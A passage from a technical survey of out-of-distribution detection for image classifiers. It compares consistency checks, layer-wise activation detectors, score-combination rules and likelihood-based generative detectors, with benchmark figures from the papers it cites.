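$\Delta$ is the change in the list of logits. For the cat-dog classifier with logits of 6 and 1, the margin is 5. The smallest change that closes it lowers "cat" by 2.5 and raises "dog" by 2.5, and has length $5/\sqrt2 \approx 3.54$. Whether a prediction changes therefore depends on the original margin, which can be computed from the network's output, and on how far the alteration moves the logits. Consistency can add information only if the alteration moves the logits differently for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same original logits.

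Kalita and Singh grouped clean images with similar margins and used the size of the movement to separate right predictions from wrong ones within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance. Most of the images whose predictions changed had small margins, and MSP already ranks those as doubtful.

The same test would work for layer agreement. Inner activations can contain more information than the logits, but this helps a detector only if the layers disagree more on wrong predictions than on correct ones with the same logits. Kaya and colleagues' results suggest that they do, but Chen and colleagues' layer-based model beat MSP only when many of the training labels were wrong. SelfChecker's published comparisons don't include MSP as a baseline, so they can't settle the question.

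Kalita and Singh likewise found that consistency helped when the network's confidence was distorted. When they added noise to CIFAR-10 images, which made the networks badly overconfident, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Checking consistency under light blur alone worked even better, scoring 0.878 against the margin's 0.753, because blurring removes some of the noise and so changes predictions that depended on it.

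Combining consistency with confidence helped much in detecting a type of noise only when the detector had trained on other types of noise. That detector improved on confidence alone by 0.067, while one trained on every other family of corruption, but no noise, improved on it by just 0.002. Supervised detectors have the same weakness with kinds of bad input missing from their training.

The largest gain was on adversarial images. For faint PGD attacks, consistency separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83, while MSP scored 0.37, worse than chance, because PGD raises the network's confidence. Movement in the penultimate activations under the same six alterations scored highest, at 0.91. On house numbers, which were unfamiliar to the network, movement scored only 0.77, compared with 0.89 for MSP.

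An attacker who takes the consistency test into account can defeat it. When Kalita and Singh rewarded their attack for keeping the network's predictions stable, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.09 at a somewhat larger pixel budget. But the attack then changed the network's prediction on only 6% of images, down from 98%, so it rarely produced a prediction that was both wrong and stable. Kalita and Singh tried only one such attack, and a better one might change more predictions while keeping them stable.

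## Choosing layers and combining their scores

Every activation-based detector uses activations from particular layers, and the best layer depends on how the input differs from the training data. Using several layers avoids having to pick one, but the detector must then combine several scores into one decision, and combining them poorly can make it less accurate than a detector that uses a single layer.

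### What each depth keeps

The early layers of the cat-dog ResNet-50 respond to edges, colours and fine texture, and the middle layers respond to larger patterns, such as fur or part of an ear. Training has shaped the late layers to separate cats from dogs, so they keep less information about lighting, background and camera noise, which don't help with that task.

Early layers should reveal blur, noise and odd textures, while late layers should reveal an unfamiliar object in an otherwise ordinary photograph. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found roughly this pattern in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022). They attached a one-class SVM to each of 13 layers of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. The first seven SVMs caught most of the house numbers, textures and plain-coloured squares, and the last two caught most of the LSUN scenes and TinyImageNet objects.

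Performance rose and fell with depth. On all five OOD sets mixed together, the AUROC was 60.2% at the first layer, 89.6% at the third, 66.0% at the ninth and 91.6% at the last. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the AUROC was higher at the third layer (83.7%) than at the last (73.5%), and at the twelfth it was 37.8%, worse than chance. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the network together with the SVMs, so it was not strictly frozen.

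Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, kept the network frozen and added layers to their detector one step at a time. It starts with the penultimate activations of a ResNet-18 and adds convolutional layers, working backwards. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

| Layers read | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD |
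|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 92.52 | 90.04 | 83.48 | 79.62 |
| With the last convolutional layer | 92.94 | 90.25 | 84.74 | 77.73 |
| With the last two | 94.47 | 90.67 | 88.03 | 77.45 |
| With the last three | 95.24 | 90.75 | 90.01 | 77.05 |
| With the last four | 95.45 | 90.68 | 89.91 | 76.21 |

Using earlier layers improved detection of far-OOD images. For near-OOD images, it made little difference to detection on CIFAR-10 and made it worse on CIFAR-100. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that near-OOD images have much the same small-scale patterns as normal ones, so early layers mostly add noise. They describe the far-OOD sets as covariate shift, but the digits and textures in those sets are also new classes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of a change in appearance.

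### The best layer in hindsight

How much could a detector gain if it always read the right layer? Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, estimated this with an oracle, a hypothetical detector that has access to the answers. They reduced the activations $a_l^i(x)$ at each layer $l$ to one number, the energy:

$$E_l(x)=-T\log\sum_i e^{a_l^i(x)/T}$$

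$T$ is a temperature. The largest activations dominate the sum, so strong activations give a low energy. An established output-based detector computes this energy from the logits and treats high energy as a sign of OOD data. The oracle computes the energy at every hidden layer, picks the layer that best separates the normal test images from the OOD ones, and reports that layer's AUROC.

With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the oracle scored 90.25% on near-OOD images and 96.00% on far-OOD images, while the logits scored 87.58% and 91.21%. The gap was wider for covariate shift. Guglielmo and Masana applied 19 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images, and the oracle beat the logits on all of them, with an average AUROC of 93.9% against 78.1%. The AUROC rose from 71.3% to 96.7% for fog and from 56.5% to 83.0% for a change in brightness. But if a detector should accept corrupted images, as in Zhang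 and colleagues' benchmark, a layer that reacts to brightness causes false alarms.

These figures are an upper bound on what one hidden layer can achieve with this score. The oracle chooses the layer after seeing which test images are OOD, which a usable detector couldn't do. It also chooses the score's direction. At some layers the OOD images had lower energy than the normal ones, so the oracle reversed the score, which turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8. Picking the best of many layers and two directions would usually give an AUROC above 0.5 even if every layer were useless.

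Even with these advantages, the oracle scored lower than the logits in 8 of 24 comparisons across three network designs and four normal datasets. Six of those eight comparisons involved near-OOD images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the best hidden layer scored 71.57% on near-OOD images, while the logits scored 80.91%.

Guglielmo and Masana then tried to get these gains without an oracle. For each image, they listed the energies of all the layers and measured how unusual the list was compared with those of the training images. Of the three measures they tried, the distance to the nearest neighbours did best on average, but its AUROC was below that of the logits on both near-OOD (85.09%) and far-OOD images (88.98%). The Mahalanobis distance beat the logits on house numbers (94.25% against 91.79%) and textures (93.32% against 89.47%) but scored only 63.73% on scenes. Retraining the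 network so that the energies separated normal images from a sample of OOD images raised the far-OOD AUROC to 98.48%, but it lowered the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.33% to 78.2%.

### A Mahalanobis distance at every layer

A widely used way to combine layers comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues, who published *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* in 2018. At each layer $l$, the detector finds the average activations $\mu_{l,c}$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma_l$, shared by all the classes, which describes how activations vary around those averages. The score at that layer is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

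$$M_l(x)=\min_c\,(a_l(x)-\mu_{l,c})^{\top}\,\Sigma_l^{-1}\,(a_l(x)-\mu_{l,c})$$

The matrix $\Sigma_l^{-1}$ makes the distance relative to how much activations usually vary in each direction. Suppose activations vary around their class average with a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An image whose activations are 2 units from the "cat" average has a squared distance of 1 if the difference is in the first direction and 16 if it is in the second.

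The detector then adds up the layers, giving each a weight $w_l$:

$$S(x)=\sum_l w_l\,M_l(x)$$

Logistic regression fits the weights by turning the weighted sum into a probability that the input is abnormal and matching these probabilities as closely as possible to the labels in a validation set. The class averages and the covariance matrix need only normal data, but the validation set must also contain abnormal inputs. Wang and colleagues object that such inputs are hard to obtain and that using them makes the detector vulnerable to kinds missing from the validation set. Because this method fits one weight per layer instead of thousands, it is less prone to overfitting than the supervised detectors, but a bad choice of examples can still give the wrong layers too much weight.

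The results on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark are poor. Yahiaoui and colleagues reproduce them for two versions, one that reads a single layer and one that combines several. On CIFAR-10, combining layers lowered the AUROC from 89.72% to 73.90% for far-OOD images and from 84.20% to 60.43% for near-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, the combined version had an AUROC of 46.31% for near-OOD images, which is below chance.

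Guglielmo and Masana suspect that the cause is the assumption that each class follows a Gaussian distribution, which may not hold in hidden layers. The layer weights could also contribute. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the combined version scored 99.17% on handwritten digits but 52.47% on textures, which might happen if the most heavily weighted layers suited only digits.

### Taking the highest score

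The detector that Wang and colleagues built, LA-OOD, avoids fitting weights. It runs the one-class SVM of every layer and uses the highest anomaly score:

$$s(x)=\max_l\,C_l(a_l(x))$$

In effect, LA-OOD selects one layer for each input. It might select the fifth layer for a house number and the last for an unfamiliar scene. Before training the SVMs, Wang and colleagues standardise each layer's activations so that no layer is selected merely because its scores cover a wider range. They tune the SVMs on artificial outliers made from normal activations, so the method needs no real OOD samples.

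With the VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, LA-OOD had an average FPR95 of 25.5% over the five OOD sets, compared with 35.4% for Abdelzad and colleagues' one-class SVM, which uses a single layer, and 45.9% for MSP. Wang and colleagues chose the SVM's layer using iSUN, a set of scenes. The SVM's AUROC was slightly higher than LA-OOD's on LSUN, also a set of scenes (88.0% against 87.3%), but lower on textures (92.2% against 97.4%), so the layer chosen using scenes was less suitable for textures.

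The plain-coloured images raise LA-OOD's averages because it detects them almost perfectly. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, LA-OOD's average AUROC was 83.4% and ODIN's was 76.8%. Without those images, the averages would be 79.3% for LA-OOD and 80.5% for ODIN. On LSUN scenes alone, LA-OOD scored 65.3% and ODIN 77.5%.

This weakness may arise because, with the maximum, an unusually high score at just one layer is enough to raise a false alarm on a normal image. The threshold has to be high enough to accept such images, so a moderately high score at the last layer no longer reaches it, even when that score is the only sign of an unfamiliar scene.

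### Correcting for many tests

If each layer has its own threshold and the detector flags any input that fails at one or more layers, adding layers can raise the false-positive rate. Suppose twelve layers each reject 5% of normal inputs. If their errors are independent, a normal input passes all twelve with probability $0.95^{12}\approx0.54$, so the detector rejects about 46% of normal inputs. If all twelve layers erred on the same inputs, the rate would stay at 5%. The rate for a real network is probably somewhere between these two values.

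Li, Li and colleagues (2024) borrow corrections for this problem from statistics in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*. Their method, MLOD, first converts each layer's score into a p-value, the share of normal validation images that look at least as abnormal as the input at that layer. A p-value of 0.03 means that 3% do. This puts all the layers on the same scale, and for normal inputs the p-values at any layer are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

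They compare five ways of combining the $m$ p-values at a permitted false-alarm rate of $\alpha$. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and flags the input if, for any $k$, the $k$th is at most $\alpha k/m$. With twelve layers and $\alpha=0.05$, it flags the input if at least one p-value is no higher than about 0.0042, two are no higher than about 0.0083, three are no higher than 0.0125, and so on. Two variants of this rule adjust the limits, one to allow for dependence between layers.

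Fisher's method multiplies the evidence together:

$$F=-2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i$$

Fisher's method flags the input if its statistic $F$ exceeds a cut-off from the chi-square distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom, which is 36.4 for twelve layers. The Cauchy combination test averages $\tan((0.5-p_i)\pi)$ over the layers and flags the input if the average exceeds 6.31. This function grows very quickly as $p_i$ approaches zero, so one layer with a very small $p_i$ can decide the result.

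The methods can disagree about the same input, as two examples show:

| Rule | Twelve layers at 0.2 | One layer at 0.001, eleven at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any layer below 0.05 | Accept | Flag |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Accept | Flag |
| Fisher | Flag ($F=38.6$) | Accept ($F=29.1$) |
| Cauchy | Accept (1.38) | Flag (26.5) |

Fisher's method is better than the others at detecting an input that is slightly odd at every layer, but worse when the input is very odd at a single layer. Its cut-off is valid only if the layers are independent. If all twelve p-values were always equal, $F$ would exceed 36.4 whenever they fell below about 0.22, and the detector would reject 22% of normal inputs. A designer can avoid this by computing $F$ for held-out normal images and setting the threshold at their 95th percentile, which accounts for any dependence between the layers. The threshold for LA-OOD's maximum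 can be set the same way.

MLOD's best results come from Fisher's method applied to nearest-neighbour distances in a ResNet-18. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the average FPR95 fell from 24.09% with the last layer alone to 7.47%. With CIFAR-100, it fell from 67.84% to 34.76%. The gains were much smaller with MSDNet, a network with built-in classifiers at five depths, where MLOD combined confidence scores. Fisher's method lowered the average FPR95 from 50.20% to 48.80% with MSP and from 32.00% to 29.12% with the energy score. On images of house numbers, however, it raised the energy score's FPR95 from 34.09% to 40.02%.

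For texture images and a CIFAR-10 network, Li and colleagues report an FPR95 of 20.71% and an AUROC of 65.27% with the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, but these figures are inconsistent. A detector that accepts 95% of normal images and rejects 79.29% of textures must give the texture the higher score in at least $0.95\times0.7929=75\%$ of random pairs of one texture and one normal image, so its AUROC must be at least 75%. Either the two figures come from different scores or the detector accepted fewer than 95% of normal images. In the second case, the improvement with Fisher's method may be overstated.

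### Selecting layers without abnormal examples

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) ask whether intermediate layers help in large pretrained models, and whether a designer can choose among them without OOD data. They test seven families of vision model, with ImageNet-1K as the normal data. One is CLIP, which places pictures and captions in a common space, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". The baseline detector, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), applies a softmax to the similarities between the picture and the captions and takes the highest value, much as MSP does with class scores.

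Meza De la Jara and colleagues score an intermediate layer by passing its activations through the model's existing final component, with no further training. This component is the projection into the space shared by images and text for CLIP, and the layer that produces class scores for ordinary classifiers. Most models did best at the final layer, though some did better at an earlier one, such as a ResNet version of CLIP at an early layer. The researchers call the gains from a single intermediate layer "at best, marginal and inconsistent".

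Combinations did better. They averaged the scores of several layers, always including the final one, and found that three to six well-chosen layers gave the largest gains. To choose them, they compute the averaged score of each candidate combination for a set of unlabelled normal images and sort the scores into the bins of a histogram. If $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$, the entropy is:

$$H=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b$$

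They pick the combination with the lowest entropy, which is the one whose scores for normal images are most concentrated. The entropy $H$ is 0.69 when scores are divided equally between two bins and 2.77 when they are spread evenly over sixteen. SelfChecker, by contrast, needs labelled validation images to choose its layers.

Low entropy is preferred because tightly grouped normal scores leave more room for OOD scores to fall outside the group, but OOD scores may still fall inside it. With fixed bins, a combination that gave almost the same score to every image, normal or OOD, would also have very low entropy. In a comparison of selection methods, entropy performed best, but random combinations did about as well on average and varied far more. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging layers at all, and the entropy rule mainly helps avoid poor combinations.

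The abstract reports gains of up to 10% on far-OOD benchmarks and over 7% on near-OOD ones, but the paper measures these gains in different ways, and they depend on the baseline. With the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, the method's average far-OOD FPR95 was 30.70%, compared with 42.27% for MCM and 33.12% for the strongest competitor. Its average far-OOD AUROC was 93.54%, compared with 90.83% for MCM. On near-OOD images, its AUROC was 75.71%, compared with 68.12% for MCM and 72.63% for the best competitor that needs no training. The results also varied between test sets, and on SUN scenes the FPR95 worsened from 37.41% to 45.58%.

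Not every model benefited, either. The FPR95 of the larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP fell only from 37.16% to 37.09%, and supervised vision transformers also changed little. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute CLIP's larger gains to layers that hold different information but often predict the same class. How a model was trained therefore matters, though two newer models trained on pictures and captions did not show the same benefit.

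### Prototypes and boxes

Two papers from March 2026 combine layers of a frozen network using normal data only. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, reduce each layer to one vector per class. They average every channel over the image, scale the resulting list $z_l(x)$ to length one, and average these lists over a small set of labelled normal images to obtain a prototype $p_{l,c}$ for each class. A new image's anomaly score comes from its cosine similarity to the best-matching prototype at each layer:

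$$s(x)=1-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\max_c\,\cos\big(z_l(x),\,p_{l,c}\big)$$

Here $L$ is 3, for the last three stages of the network, which have equal weight. Gul and colleagues found that giving more weight to an early, middle or late stage worked less well. Usually, 5% to 10% of the training images were enough to build good prototypes.

The detector that Yahiaoui and colleagues call Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS) records ranges instead of averages. For every channel of a convolutional layer, it notes the lowest activation, the highest activation and the fraction of positions at which the channel is active. It divides the training images of each class into clusters with similar patterns of activity, about 70 per class for CIFAR-10, and stores the lowest and highest value of each measurement in each cluster. These ranges form a box. If $\phi_j(x)$ is measurement $j$ for a new image, and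 $B_k$ is the set of boxes for the predicted class $k$, the basic score is:

$$s(x)=\min_{b\in B_k}\sum_j \mathbf{1}\big[\phi_j(x)\notin[L_{b,j},\,U_{b,j}]\big]$$

Like RangeAD, this method counts the measurements that fall outside their normal range, but it uses separate ranges for each cluster and takes the count from the cluster whose ranges fit the input best. A second version adds up how far the measurements fall outside those ranges. Either version can also average the scores for all the classes, weighted by the probability the network gives each class, which helps when the network is unsure which class to predict.

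The two methods differ in how they treat disagreement between layers. Suppose an image matches dogs at one stage and cats at the next two. Prototype Fusion picks the best class at each stage separately, so this image can score as well as one that matches cats at all three stages. BBAS compares all the layers with the same box. If the network predicts "cat", activations typical of dogs can fall outside the cat boxes at the first stage and raise the anomaly score. BBAS therefore partly checks whether the layers agree, although Yahiaoui and colleagues present it as a measure of distance.

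Prototype Fusion and BBAS have no common test, but both do best on images that differ clearly from the training data. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, Prototype Fusion scored 95.52% on images of house numbers, compared with 72.92% for MSP. On CIFAR-10 images, which are much more like the training data, it scored 74.47%, slightly below MSP's 75.62%. BBAS with the counting score, averaged over class probabilities, scored 88.65% on CIFAR-100's far-OOD sets, compared with 82.40% for a nearest-neighbour detector at the penultimate layer. On the near-OOD sets it scored 79.96%, slightly below the nearest-neighbour detector (80.18%) and MSP (80.27%).

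BBAS did well on ImageNet, scoring 95.11% on far-OOD images and 78.60% on near-OOD ones, but these results are harder to interpret. BBAS used only the penultimate layer and the last convolutional layer, so the results provide little evidence about earlier layers. Weighting by class probabilities also added 3.3 points to the far-OOD score and 3.1 to the near-OOD score, so part of the success came from the network's output.

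Prototype Fusion averaged 87.00% with a ResNet-50. Gul and colleagues rank it first, but LaREx, a detector that models the density of features under random dropout, scored higher in their table, at 88.99%. Prototype Fusion had the lower FPR95 (43.02% against 45.62%). Several baseline results in that comparison look wrong. The energy score averaged 50.30%, whereas Guglielmo and Masana report 89.47% for the same type of network on partly different far-OOD sets. ReAct, which limits unusually large activations, scored 26.55%. A working detector should not do that badly, so the comparison with these baselines deserves little weight.

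### Why the results disagree

Guglielmo and Masana often found a hidden layer that beat the network's output, while Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that the final layer was usually best. Oracle layer selection explains only part of this difference, since the second group also measured every layer on the OOD test sets and would have seen a better one. The difference more likely comes from how each group scored the layers. Guglielmo and Masana used an energy score, which can be computed from any list of activations. Meza De la Jara and colleagues passed intermediate activations through a component trained to interpret the final ones, so a layer may perform poorly even if it contains useful information, because the component can't use it.

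The same consideration may explain why combining all the layers failed for Guglielmo and Masana but worked for MLOD. Both methods used nearest neighbours, but Guglielmo and Masana reduced each layer to a single energy value before looking for neighbours, whereas MLOD searched among the layer's activations and then reduced the result to one number. Two images with different activations can have the same energy, so reducing the layer first may have discarded useful differences.

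The choice of test images accounts for much of the remaining variation in results. House numbers, textures and plain colours favour detectors that use early layers, so these detectors' benchmark averages rise with the share of such images. Near-OOD results on CIFAR-100 show the opposite pattern, both for BBAS and for Guglielmo and Masana's oracle.

ImageNet-1K seems to be an exception, because intermediate layers also helped with its near-OOD images. The oracle outperformed the logits on these images by 3 to 20 points with all three network designs. But "near" here only means that existing detectors did worse on those datasets, and most of those detectors use the penultimate layer or the output. Choosing images on which late layers do badly leaves more room for other layers to improve detection, even if the images don't resemble the training classes especially closely.

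## Comparing activation-based and input-level detectors

An input-level detector can use information that the protected network discards, but its own model has to learn which differences between images matter. That model may be a generative model that estimates how probable the input is, a model that reconstructs the input, or a separate classifier trained to tell normal inputs from abnormal ones.

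### Scoring an image by its likelihood

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data, and some generative models can compute a probability density $p(x)$ for any input. The natural anomaly score is then the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(x)$. Normalizing flows suit this purpose because they compute the density exactly. A flow is a network $f$ that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information, so it can also run backwards. Training makes the lists for normal images follow a simple distribution $p_Z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The score is:

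$$-\log p(x)=-\log p_Z(f(x))-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term grows as the list moves away from the centre of the Gaussian. The determinant measures how much the flow stretches the space around the image, and more stretching means a higher density there.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Adaptive Computer Vision* (2023) notes that flows often fail at OOD detection even though they look ideal for it. Training minimises the average of the score over the normal images. A density has to add up to one over all possible images, so raising it in one region lowers it in others, and one would expect foreign images to get a lower density.

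Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues were among the first to report the failure, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 photographs and trained another on Fashion-MNIST clothing images. They then measured bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values. Lower values mean that the model treats the images as more likely.

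| Glow trained on | Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. The flow therefore gives a typical house-number image a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical photograph from its training dataset. A detector that flagged low likelihoods would reject the photographs before the house numbers.

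When a flow is trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the whole distribution of likelihoods for house numbers is shifted higher than the one for the photographs, so a few odd images don't explain the difference in averages. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with two other types of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference. However, a flow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs the higher likelihood.

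### Why foreign images can look more normal

An input-level density model can assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution data than to in-distribution data, partly because the out-of-distribution data can lie closer to the mean. Suppose one pixel value has mean 0 and variance 4 in the in-distribution data, and a Gaussian model has learned this exactly. Its log density at $x$ is a constant minus $x^2/8$. The average of $x^2/8$ is 0.5 over in-distribution data, but only 0.125 over out-of-distribution data with the same mean and a variance of 1. The out-of-distribution data therefore get a higher average log density, even though the model is perfect.

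The house numbers dataset and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less. Summed over all positions, the variances of the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues say that the house numbers dataset "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They derived an approximate formula for flows whose determinant is the same for every image, and it predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers than for CIFAR-10, whatever the flow's weights. The formula also implies that lowering an image's contrast should raise its likelihood, and likelihoods did rise when they greyed images from both datasets.

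That formula doesn't cover ordinary flows, whose determinant varies from image to image. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked at what the layers of such flows learn. Each layer leaves some of its inputs, $x_{\text{id}}$, unchanged and uses them to shift and scale the rest:

$$y_{\text{change}}=\big(x_{\text{change}}+t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\odot \exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big)$$

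Large values of $s$ raise the likelihood through the determinant, but they also magnify the bracketed term, which pushes the result away from the centre of the Gaussian. A large $s$ therefore raises the overall likelihood only if the bracketed term is close to zero, which means that $-t$ has to predict the hidden pixels accurately.

Predicting the hidden pixels takes little knowledge of the objects in the picture. In a common design, visible and hidden pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, usually of a similar colour. A flow trained only on clothing could fill in the hidden pixels of a handwritten digit almost perfectly. The likelihood therefore reflects how easily a flow can predict pixels from one another, which is easiest in pictures with large plain areas. In Nalisnick and colleagues' tests, images of a single constant colour had the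 highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 flow.

The training objective alone can't prevent a flow from assigning high likelihood to foreign images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of foreign images, another density exists that gives every training image the same likelihood and the foreign images arbitrarily high likelihood. Both densities satisfy the training objective equally well, so the design of the flow largely determines which kind it learns. Flows do have the capacity to separate two datasets, and did so when the researchers trained them to raise the likelihood of one and lower that of the other, but this method requires examples of the out-of-distribution inputs.

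### Correcting the likelihood

Two repairs subtract whatever makes an image easy to predict in general. Ren and colleagues, whose work Kirichenko and colleagues summarise, blame statistics of the background that dominate the likelihood. They train a second model to capture these and use a likelihood ratio:

$$s(x)=\log p_{\text{background}}(x)-\log p(x)$$

Serrà and colleagues found that flows favour simple images, so they correct for complexity. If $L(x)$ is the number of bits that a lossless compression program needs to store the image, the score is:

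$$s(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x)$$

The CIFAR-10 flow gives photographs an average negative log-likelihood of 10,641 bits and house numbers an average of 7,339. Suppose the compression program needs 18,000 bits for a typical photograph and 12,000 for a typical house number. Subtracting the compressed sizes gives corrected scores of −7,359 and −4,661, so the house number is now more abnormal than the photograph.

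These corrections have a better justification than the fact that they help. Cottier (2020), in *Benchmarking deep networks for out-of-distribution detection*, defines how far out of distribution an input is by comparing two distributions, $p_i$ for the training data and $p_w$ for the much wider range of data that might occur:

$$s(x)=\log p_w(x)-\log p_i(x)$$

On this definition, an input is foreign if it is much more likely under the wider range of data than under the training data, so a low likelihood is not enough by itself. The background model and the compression program are both substitutes for $p_w$, which is unknown, and how well the corrected score works depends on which substitute is used. If a foreign photograph is about as complex as a normal one, the complexity correction has no difference in complexity to remove.

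Kirichenko and colleagues also redesigned the flow to pass its internal predictions through a narrow layer, which makes copying neighbouring pixels difficult. A redesigned flow trained on clothing correctly gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing, but one trained on photographs of faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

"Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data" reports better results when flows are trained on image features instead of pixels. The features were 1,792 values per image from EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Flows trained on features of faces or of house numbers had an AUROC close to 100% for both of the other datasets. A flow trained on features of CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of only 73% for house numbers, but it usually gave them lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, as it should. The smaller number of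 dimensions probably does not explain the improvement, since 1,792 is more than half of the 3,072 pixel values in each image.

This is the clearest evidence that features are a better basis for detection than pixels, because the density model and the datasets stayed the same. It doesn't show that the features have to come from the protected network, since they came from EfficientNet, a separate model. GeneralAD also relies on a pretrained model other than the network it protects, as does Zhang and colleagues' 2025 detector of altered faces.

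### Rebuilding the image, or classifying it directly

An autoencoder rebuilds an image $x$ from a short code, and training on normal images minimises the squared difference between $x$ and the result $\hat x$. This difference then serves as the anomaly score:

$$s(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2$$

Detection by reconstruction error assumes that an autoencoder's code can capture only regularities found in normal images, so the autoencoder will rebuild other images badly. In *READ* (2023), Jiang, Ge and colleagues found that this held for only some out-of-distribution images. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 rebuilt simple images, such as house numbers, better than CIFAR-10 photographs. It rebuilt images of similar complexity about as well as normal ones, and only more detailed images produced the expected large errors. Reconstruction error is therefore biased towards simple images, as likelihood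 is.

A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, offers another way to rebuild an image. The detector first adds a chosen amount of random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. The model, trained on normal images, then removes the noise, and the score is again the difference between the result and the original. The noise level has the same role as the length of the code. With little noise, the model can restore a foreign object because most of it stays visible, while with heavy noise the model has to fill in so much that it also changes normal images. A detector can average the scores over several noise levels to avoid depending on a single level, but every step of noise removal needs another pass through the model.

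A separate classifier takes the image as input and outputs the probability that it is abnormal, $g(x)=P(\text{abnormal}\mid x)$, without reconstructing the image. It is trained in the same way as supervised detectors on activations, and in tests by Shafaei and colleagues it had the same weakness on kinds of abnormal input that were missing from training.

### Results for new classes

Published comparisons of activation-based and input-level detectors use different networks, definitions of abnormal inputs and metrics, so their results can be ranked only within each study. Some report AUROC, some report the rate of alarms at one threshold, and some report accuracy.

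Cottier's benchmark is useful because it tests new classes and new image sources separately. He trained classifiers on random halves of the classes in each dataset. In one test, the abnormal images came from other datasets, such as textures, house numbers, scenes and random noise. In the other, they came from the unused half of the same dataset, so only the objects were new. The input-level detector is a Gaussian mixture model, which approximates the distribution of normal images with a sum of several Gaussians. TwinNet is the only detector in the benchmark that uses hidden activations. It copies the trained network's pattern of active neurons into eight partly random networks and flags an input when their average confidence is low. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

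| Training data | Abnormal images | Gaussian mixture | MSP | TwinNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Other datasets | 64.6 | 88.4 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Unused classes | 49.1 | 82.9 | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Other datasets | 66.3 | 79.5 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unused classes | 51.0 | 76.3 | 74.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Other datasets | 33.2 | 67.4 | 53.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Unused classes | 49.4 | 72.6 | 64.5 |

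When only the objects were new, the Gaussian mixture did no better than chance, so its modest success on other datasets must have come from differences in how the images look. It scored well below chance on Tiny ImageNet, which fits the tendency of likelihoods to be higher for simpler images. TwinNet beat the Gaussian mixture every time but rarely improved on MSP, so this way of using hidden activations brought little benefit.

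With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and other datasets as the abnormal data, the Gaussian mixture had a lower AUROC than MSP but a higher average precision (52.5% against 41.6%, where chance is 16.7%). Average precision is high when abnormal images fill the top of a detector's ranking, so the mixture apparently gave some of them, perhaps the random noise, scores that almost no normal image reached. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms might therefore prefer the mixture in that setting.

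A Gaussian mixture is a crude model of photographs, so its failure doesn't show that better models would fail too. Cottier also tested a method called Random Prior, in which one network learns to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. A large error suggests that the input is unfamiliar. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 50.3% for other datasets and 45.2% for unused classes. It separated the training images from all others, including new photographs of the same classes. It would be good at recognising whether a particular picture was in the training set, but that isn't the detector's purpose.

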